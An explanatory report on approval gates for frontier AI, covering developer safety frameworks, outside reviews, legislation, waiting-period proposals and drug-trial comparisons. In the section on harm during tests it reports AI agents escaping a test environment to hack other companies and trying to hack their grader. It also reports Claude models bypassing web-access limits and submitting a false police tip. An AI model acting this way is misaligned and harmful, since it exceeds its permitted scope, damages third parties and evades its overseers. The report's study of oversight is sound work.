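They say that none of this proves approval is impossible. It becomes more plausible if a small number of companies build the most capable models, if regulators can detect large training runs, and if testers agree on common methods that give informative results. The first condition is in tension with the capture argument, because a concentrated industry is easier to supervise but critics fear that supervision will concentrate it further.

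The history of drug regulation gives them some hope. The American law of 1906 let the government inspect medicines and remove them from the market, but not block most drugs before sale. The government gained that power in the 1930s, and a requirement to prove that drugs work followed in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved. Rules also spread between countries, and not always the weakest ones. Europe long had looser drug approval than the United States, then moved closer to the American system.

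For AI, Carpenter and Ezell recommend that governments first learn from lighter measures, such as registering models, reporting incidents and comparing test methods. Liability could operate alongside approval, as it does in medicine. *Certified Safe*, which cites their paper, also proposes preparatory steps before its gates take effect.

A gradual approach assumes that early mistakes will be small enough to learn from. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst harms might be hard to recover from, and that this could justify stricter rules from the start, before anyone has the experience to write them well.

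## The case for gates run by developers and checked from outside

Under a middle position, developers set the thresholds and run the tests, but the law requires them to publish their rules, follow them and let outsiders check the results. Its advocates agree with critics of licensing that a model's developers know best where it might be dangerous and can change a test within days. They also agree with supporters of legal gates that a private promise is worth little if nobody can see whether the company kept it.

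The rules are in a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic's experience is a good argument for letting the developer write it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) logs changes since the first version of September 2023. In October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand, and a legislature would have been slower than the board.

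### From a test result to a release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a recent example of how a framework leads to a release decision. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Under the definition in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical in hacking if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

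Astra went through the framework in five steps:

1. Testing. In early August 2026, OpenAI's evaluations of the unreleased model showed a large advance in programming and hacking.
2. Comparison with the threshold. On 6 August the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical, and it treated that doubt as reason enough to act.
3. Safeguards. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, monitored the model wherever it worked as an agent, and expanded its tests of whether the safeguards would hold.
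4. Second assessment. On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company announced that the model did meet the threshold, the first to do so.
5. Decision. Under the framework, a Safety Advisory Group of staff gives advice and OpenAI's leaders decide, with a board committee overseeing them. On 3 September the company released Astra broadly, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections against harmful hacking.

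OpenAI's gate delayed some of its training, although no law required the delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, for the models the company meant to release next. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The two reasons were Astra and a security incident.

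But general release came only 27 days after the first public warning, and OpenAI had not decided beforehand what it would have to show. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that OpenAI had set a Critical threshold without yet specifying how it would respond to a model that crossed it. So OpenAI had about four weeks to work out what safeguards such a model needed, build them and judge whether they were good enough. During that time it also announced that it needed a broader approach than the existing framework. In the hypothetical case of Tern, this would be like choosing the number of specialists, and how many may succeed, after seeing the three break-ins.

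### If a rival is less careful

Under OpenAI's framework, the company would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, Fortune (2025) reported. Before that, OpenAI had said it would release nothing above "medium" risk.

Anthropic's policy used to be much closer to a pure gate. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in 2025, Anthropic could release a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds, or if it had crossed one and the required safeguards were in place. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic had promised from the start to pause development and release if it could not get the safeguards ready in time.

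It rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July and has four thresholds:

- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons.
- A model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones.
- People rely on a model so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely.
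- AI could do the work of Anthropic's whole research staff, or has dramatically sped up AI progress.

Anthropic now has two sets of safeguards for each threshold. It plans to adopt the first whatever its rivals do. It thinks the whole industry should adopt the second, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two sets differ little for known weapons, where Anthropic expects to meet both, but they differ greatly for automated research. There, the industry standard would require a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, log and monitor all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish what it finds.

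Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations once it has a model past the automated-research threshold. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and Anthropic does not yet match them. Neither promise covers the race people worry about most, a close one in which at least one company is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

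The chief executive and a staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the board.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) calls the thresholds critical capability levels. The company reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one. This framework too describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, since they do little good if only one developer adopts them.

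### What the companies changed, and why

| Date | Change | The company's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic drops its fixed tests and its sixfold safety margin below a threshold | Fixed methods go out of date, and the science cannot yet say how large a margin should be |
| March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define the tests for the next safety level before it needs them | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
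| April 2025 | OpenAI drops the "medium" limit and adds the clause on rivals | Safety will depend more and more on real-world safeguards |
| May 2025 | Anthropic no longer requires its security standard to stop sophisticated insiders | At this level, the danger comes more from users who get round the filters than from theft |
| February 2026 | Anthropic makes its promise to pause depend on its rivals | A lone pause could make the world less safe |
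| April 2026 | Anthropic lets its Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | None given in the log |
| July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions, but may show the full risk report to as few as 200 employees | Some of the information is too sensitive for a growing staff |

OpenAI's reason is from *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), where the company also promised stronger requirements for what counts as reducing a risk enough. Anthropic's reason for the February 2026 change is from the introduction to its policy, and the others are from its log. Most of the changes in the table loosen something, and most of the reasons are sensible taken one at a time. For example, Anthropic admitted in 2024 that in one area its tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin. Dropping the margin therefore removed a number that the company could not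 measure, but it was also the only number an outsider could have held the company to.

The threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to write a stable rule. By April 2026 readers had noticed that it was ambiguous, and that month Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling in the rate of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. If training normally becomes nine times more effective in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one and make training 81 times (9 × 9) more effective. In July Anthropic added that the threshold would not count as crossed if other factors were slowing research by as much as AI was speeding it up. A statute written in March would have contained the original ambiguity.

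### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the frameworks of twelve companies with risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They drew up 65 weighted criteria on how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. They scored every framework on every criterion and gave quotations and reasons for all 780 scores.

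Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, usually because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most had almost nothing on finding dangers not already on their lists, and for loss of control they tended to describe research they hoped to do. Many also wrote that they "may consider" steps such as a pause, so readers could not tell from the document what they would do.

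The study measured what companies had written down, which may be better or worse than what they do, and the scoring involved judgment. Some low scores are to be expected in a young field. Anthropic's score of 34 percent was for a policy the company replaced two months later.

Even so, the low scores on governance are hard to excuse. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap was largest in governance, where the best practices together would earn 75 percent against a median of 20. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Appointing a risk officer or an auditor requires no new science, and other industries did it long ago. Lawmakers could require more here without having to predict what future models will do.

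### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally because of its hacking ability. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. About two months later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

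Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much better the model was in practice at finding them. The jump supports Anthropic's caution, but the benefit to the partners is less certain, since defenders need to find a flaw before they can repair it.

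None of the four thresholds in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* concerns hacking, although the case is often cited as proof that voluntary gates work. Anthropic's leaders chose not to release the model in April, which their published thresholds did not require. The decision reflects well on their judgment but less well on the policy, because a company with the same policy and different leaders could have released the model then.

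Outside testers had a limited part in the next step. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5, the companion to Fable 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before release. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved. METR had too few hard tasks to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged that the model was roughly on trend, based on the results and a little extra evidence from Anthropic.

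### What outside reviewers can do

METR's work for Anthropic in 2026 suggests that a reviewer without legal powers can still say in public that a developer's argument fails. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. METR's May 2026 review found that the section on automated research in the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was that Anthropic relied on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions.

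The terms of these outside checks vary. METR received no payment for its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, had the model for ten business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the published summary. Anthropic could have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. The reviewers expected later work to have different terms.

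By November METR had much better access, including to a private version of the August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic had said publicly that AI progress was speeding up by a factor of less than 2, the level of the threshold, and METR calculated from the private report that the factor was 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

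Readers cannot settle the question for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. That worry is legitimate, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is some improvement, because METR does not sell AI models.

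Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models but, as Zinner notes, did not say which models or how much acceleration. Under its policy, meeting the threshold requires Anthropic to hold back a model only if the company has a clear lead, or if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. Yet *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. It is not known whether METR's review contributed to the pause.

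The policy requires an outside review if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk. But the review can come too late to affect the decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer first approve the report and send it to the board and the Trust. The reviewer then gets it within a week and has 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board looks at the report, and may require this later.

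### What the law adds

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. In this simplest form of the middle position, the company writes the rules and the state punishes breaches.

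The fine is small, at a thousandth of yearly revenue for a company that earns $1 billion. A bigger problem is that a vague framework is hard to violate. A developer that has written that it "may consider" a pause can comply by considering one, even if it never pauses. Companies were already promising little, and a law that punishes only broken promises gives them a reason to promise less.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also makes large developers publish their safety rules and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The European Union goes further by setting criteria for what the rules contain. Companies can show that they comply with its AI Act by signing a code of practice, and those that sign must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the criteria. GovAI points out that the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for all three laws, which is an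 argument for letting developers go first. It also helps explain why the state laws that passed were close to what companies already did, as CSIS found.

None of this gives an outsider the power to stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that the evaluator also lacks that power under the plan OpenAI published in June 2026. An evaluator without a veto can still matter if it may publish freely, because customers, investors and employees will read a finding that a company's safety argument is unsound. Freedom to publish therefore matters more under OpenAI's plan than it would under a licensing law.

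### A company can rewrite its own gate

Critics of the middle position say that a gate is no use if the company behind it can change it. In a small example from 2024, Anthropic had promised to test its models every three months and finished one round three days late. It disclosed the delay, then changed the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) explains on its page of policy updates that the shorter interval led to rushed tests of lower quality. That is probably true, and nobody was in danger, but the company still loosened its own requirement after failing to meet it.

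The changes of February 2026 are more serious, because Anthropic raised a threshold while it was finding it hard to show that its model was below it. On 10 February it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, which was the threshold at the time. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it liked. Two weeks later, its new policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one, which a model would cross by replacing the whole research staff or doubling the pace of progress. The change did not only loosen the policy, since Anthropic was already writing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models and the new policy has a separate threshold for that risk.

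Defenders reply that these changes are public. Critics can list Anthropic's changes because the company logs each one, usually with its reasons, and SB 53 requires companies to publish a changed framework with a justification within 30 days. An agency can also loosen its rules under pressure from politicians or the firms it regulates. Developers have also held back without being ordered to. OpenAI stopped some of its own training in August 2026 and Anthropic stopped general releases in November, both to their own disadvantage.

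The reply works for honest mistakes, where a company needs to correct a bad rule quickly. It is much weaker against competition, because rivals push every developer in the same direction and publicity does not remove the pressure. Stelling and colleagues warn that if companies measure their risk against each other's, standards could fall everywhere at once while each company keeps its word. Anthropic more or less concedes this in its own policy, where it writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which frontier developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough.

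As a compromise, a law could let a developer tighten its gate immediately but require it to wait, say, 90 days before a looser version takes effect, with an outside review published in the meantime. The company would still write and correct its own rules, but it could not loosen one just as a finished model was about to fail it.

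## The case for gates before internal use

Most of the gates described so far apply just before a finished model is released to the public. Supporters of earlier gates think this is too late. Suppose that Tern, the hypothetical hacking model, finishes training on 1 March. The company's engineers start using it the next morning to write code for its successor, while the trial of its safeguards runs until the end of April. When Tern fails the trial, the developer can still keep it from customers. But by then two months of Tern's work have gone into the next model, and a thief could have copied its weights from the company's servers at any time during those months.

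Something like this happened with GPT-6 Astra. In the four weeks before the broad release, OpenAI kept using the model internally under restrictions it chose for itself.

### Harm during tests

A model can affect outsiders while its developer is still testing it, when a rule about who may buy the model would not apply. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, and Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

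Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. One incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so a gate at release would have come too late to prevent it.

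Outside testers can cause the same kind of trouble. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 with the internet deliberately switched on and the usual hacking safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. This is awkward for supporters of legal gates, who would like this kind of government institute to be the judge.

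The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, were milder. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". AP's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in most of them, the model could not complete a task and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

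The best-known case began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. The model filled it in as a possible witness who remembered someone "matching the description", although the site gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic's instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

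The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The episode is good evidence that testing exposes outsiders to a model and that a developer can take months to notice, but it does little to support a capability threshold before internal use. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) points out that Anthropic was already selling Haiku 4.5. Filling in a web form takes no dangerous skill, so a gate for advanced hacking or biology would have let the model through. Nobody can work out how often such incidents happen from a handful of published cases. A rule about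 testing would have helped more, such as keeping the model off live websites or requiring someone to check the logs within days.

A stricter gate usually means more testing, and so more chances for this kind of accident. Drug regulators have a similar problem with first trials in humans and handle it by keeping exposure small. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it trusts its monitoring. It has also built a classifier, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, to detect unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier detects an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

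### From the employees' letter to Amodei's plan

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of frontier developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask for a slowdown now. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that the letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Dario Amodei. Nolan, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), counted over 1,200 a day later.

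By September, Amodei wanted a gate before internal use, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second is his alarm at the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The break-in did little economic damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

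His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law based on five principles:

1. Risk assessments. A developer would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would have to test frontier models.
3. Embedded evaluators. Outsiders with roughly the access of an employee would check the company's safety practices from within.
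4. A speed limit. A much stronger model would have to wait before it could help improve future models.
5. Pacing the frontier. Models past certain capability thresholds could not go into training or use without matching improvements in safety and security.

The last principle is a full capability gate that applies before release. Amodei would also let the government block internal training and use that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined administrative process. This goes well beyond his June proposal, which did not require approval even before release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, approves of two other features: states could go further than the federal law in most areas, and complying with it would not protect a company from lawsuits.

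### The waiting period

Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. He wants it because there is no obvious point at which AI-assisted research becomes dangerous. Developers have for years used models to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code that filters data. In the extreme case, a model might build its successor with no human involved or able to follow what it was doing. A wait would give people some time with each new model before it helps develop the next one, without banning AI from research.

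Anthropic is trying a shorter version on itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. It has also delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that one aim is to protect model weights better, and that other research continues. Amodei said the delay was not a response to a particular incident (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

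Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much time these measures would buy. He generously assumes that the legal wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement in a model. He estimates a median delay of about 2 months for the full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay these by about 2 weeks and 4 weeks, respectively. Putting off pretraining would gain only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All the estimates are very uncertain.

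The delays to research are close to the length of the waits, presumably because researchers keep working with the previous model and so are always a few weeks behind the best one. The lag then grows because they have slightly weaker AI help in building each new model.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) finds a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off, a number he considers optimistic. Even if the waits added up in full, they would total only 84 days.

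It is also hard to say which work the wait forbids. If an engineer asks Tern why a training run keeps crashing, the answer may make the next model both safer and more capable. Anthropic's promise depends on what the research is "aimed at", which the company itself would have to judge. Amodei's legal version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could release a series of small upgrades and claim that none was significant. A regulator could compare each upgrade with the last model that had completed its wait, but would then need a reliable way to measure capability.

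A more basic objection is that a waiting period alone is not a capability gate, because no evidence of safety is needed to end it. After the 14 days, the developer can start using the model for research even if it has learned nothing about the model.

The reply is that a date is easier to check than evidence, which people can argue about for months. Lifland thinks disputes over whether a model is safe enough are practically unavoidable with today's science. He would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research than make progress depend on safety cases. He still wants the government to be able to block a model, since he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

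A waiting period would be more useful if the model were tested during it. METR had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days in September, so Anthropic's 14-day period is long enough for about one outside evaluation of that length, with no time left to fix any problems. In 60 to 90 days, a developer whose model failed a test could fix the problem and try again. Lawmakers could turn the waiting period into a gate by setting a minimum length and extending it until the model passes.

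### Seeing inside the company

Outsiders can hardly enforce any of this if they do not know what a developer is doing with its models. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Brittney Ball (2026) highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He proposes embedded evaluators who would check whether the company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and examine both the training process and the finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work among a bank's employees in the same way. Anthropic promised such access in September and had begun working with evaluators by the end of November.

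An evaluator working inside the company might have asked why a test was running on live websites. But access is of limited help when the company itself does not know what its models have done. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some tests that had internet access, including the January test. The company later searched 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. No team of evaluators could read that many, so they too would depend on automated searches, some run by the developer's own models.

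*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would cover companies that train models with at least 10²⁶ operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. It would count internal use as "deployment", so federal safety standards would apply before a model had any customers. Every three months, developers would confidentially tell the government how far they had automated their AI research and how well people were overseeing it. They would have to report important changes within four business days.

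The government could order a company to halt dangerous development or internal use at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. The court could uphold the order only with substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. These requirements limit abuse, but officials may struggle to find evidence in three days about a model nobody outside the company has used. Standing examiners, incident reports and legal protection for whistleblowers would help. The public would see only an annual summary of the quarterly filings, so it would still have to trust others, but no longer the company alone.

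### Why not stop altogether?

Some critics think all these measures are too weak. Häggström compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the driver should stop, not just slow down. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. He would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

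Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, he does not want to give up benefits such as new medicines, and he believes that developers can build AI safely. He writes that if Anthropic stopped believing this, it would stop building AI. He also thinks a pause in 2023, when many people called for one, would have achieved little. The models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying them for dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He says that today's models are worth studying, and that another year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

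That last argument would also support a pause, at least for a while, since researchers could study today's models without building stronger ones. The disagreement is mostly about how long the work will take and whether China would wait. Lifland expects the work to take many years, longer than the American lead, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but Lifland estimates that the legal waiting period would delay the automation of AI research by only about two months. Most of that year or two would have to come from blocking the training or use of models that lack adequate safeguards.

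## What drug trial phases caught, missed and cost

Both sides of the AI dispute cite drug approval more than any other gate, supporters of gates for the disasters it prevented and critics for the medicines it delayed. Researchers have studied it for decades, so numbers can settle part of the argument, though some of the best-known ones are unreliable.

### Few people first, then many

Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company must send the FDA its laboratory and animal results and wait 30 days, during which the agency can forbid the trial. Human trials then run in three phases, each normally exposing more people to the drug than the last.

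| Step | Who takes the drug | What researchers measure | What can stop it | Share that go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Usually 20 to 100 healthy volunteers | How the body handles the drug, and which doses people tolerate | A serious reaction, or side effects past a limit set in advance | 52% |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred patients | Signs of benefit, the best dose, common side effects | Too little effect or too much harm | 29% |
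| Phase III | Usually 300 to 3,000 patients | Benefit and harm compared with a placebo or an existing treatment | Interim results that show harm, no prospect of success, or a benefit too large to withhold from the comparison group | 58% |
| FDA review | Nobody new | The whole file | Refusal | 91% |

The percentages are from the industry group BIO, which followed drug programmes from 2011 to 2020. Multiplied together, they imply that about 8 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials reach the market. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) cites an older estimate of about 10, after trials that typically last five to ten years. Phase II has the highest failure rate, usually because the drug does not work well enough, so much of the effort goes into screening out ineffective drugs rather than dangerous ones.

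Phase I trials limit the damage when animal tests have missed a danger. On 13 March 2006, doctors at a private research unit in a London hospital gave six healthy men TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. The dose was one five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated. Two other men received a placebo. Within about 90 minutes, all six who got the drug were ill because it had set off a flood of immune signals. Their organs began to fail. They all survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

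The trial limited the harm to six people, but one case would have been enough to reveal the danger. The doctors had started the doses about ten minutes apart, so most of the other men had already started theirs by the time the first man reacted. A British government panel later recommended giving such drugs to one volunteer first and waiting to see what happened.

Phase III trials can miss harms that are rare or slow to appear. If a side effect occurs in a share *p* of patients, the chance that a trial of *n* patients includes no cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5 percent when *p* is 3/*n*. So even if no one in a trial of 3,000 people has the side effect, its true rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a drug taken by ten million people could injure 10,000 of them. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026),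 a draft guide for companies, warns that trials good enough to prove a benefit may include too few patients, or treat them too briefly, to show that a drug is safe.

Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, when a longer trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes, mainly after 18 months of use. Heart attacks are common, so no individual doctor could have noticed the extra ones.

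### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors in dozens of countries later recommended it for morning sickness. About 10,000 children were born with missing or malformed limbs and other damage.

In September 1960, Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Under a 1938 law, a new drug could go on sale 60 days after the application unless the FDA objected. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, objected repeatedly. She found the safety evidence incomplete, asked about reports of nerve damage in Britain, and then asked what the drug might do to a foetus. Merrell was still waiting for approval when the German manufacturer withdrew the drug in November 1961.

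Some Americans took thalidomide even though it was not approved for sale. The 1938 law barely regulated experiments, and Merrell had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors to try on their patients. About 20,000 people received them, and at least 17 children were born with defects. Supporters of AI gates before internal use worry that an AI product could similarly do harm while it is officially still being tested.

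In October 1962, Congress closed this gap with a law that gave the FDA control over trials and required patients' consent. The law also required the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold. Previously, a company could sell a new drug if the agency didn't object within 60 days. Companies now also had to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug worked. This was the law's most expensive requirement, but it had little to do with thalidomide, which did work as a sedative and which the older safety gate had kept off the American market. Senator Estes Kefauver had been campaigning against useless and overpriced drugs for years, and the thalidomide scandal won him the votes to pass the law.

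### Why two trials

The FDA interpreted "substantial evidence" to mean two well-controlled trials, according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*. It required two mainly because a useless drug is much less likely to pass both by luck. Researchers usually design a trial so that a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of appearing effective. The chance of that happening in two independent trials is 1/40 × 1/40, or 1 in 1,600.

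How much this matters depends on how many candidate drugs work. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 do, and each trial has 80 percent power, meaning it detects a working drug four times out of five.

| | Pass one trial | Pass two trials |
|---|---|---|
| Working drugs (100 at the start) | 80 | 64 |
| Useless drugs (900 at the start) | 22.5 | 0.6 |
| Share of passing drugs that work | 78% | 99% |

In general, if a share *π* of candidates work, the power is *b* and the error rate is *a*, the share of drugs that work among those passing *k* trials is

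*πbᵏ* / (*πbᵏ* + (1 − *π*)*aᵏ*).

The second trial removes about 22 useless drugs but also 16 that work, so it reduces false approvals but increases false refusals. The FDA's leaders said in 2026 that a trial costs $30 million to $150 million. At that price, running a second trial for all 102 or so drugs that passed the first would cost $3 billion to $15 billion, or between $140 million and $700 million for each useless drug removed.

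If half the candidates work, which is more realistic for drugs that have got through phase II, 97 percent of the drugs that pass a single trial are effective. Requiring a second trial would then cost between $1 billion and $5 billion for each ineffective drug it caught. If only 1 candidate in 100 works, just 24 percent of the drugs that pass a single trial are effective, and a second trial looks well worth its cost.

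The 1 in 1,600 figure also assumes that the two trials fail independently. A single large trial could match it by using a stricter error rate, which is roughly what Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, told STAT in December 2025. But that protects only against chance errors. If the trial measures the wrong thing, or patients can guess who got the placebo, the result may be wrong however many people take part. According to the FDA draft, even an exact repeat can have the same flaws, and two trials of different designs may be more persuasive.

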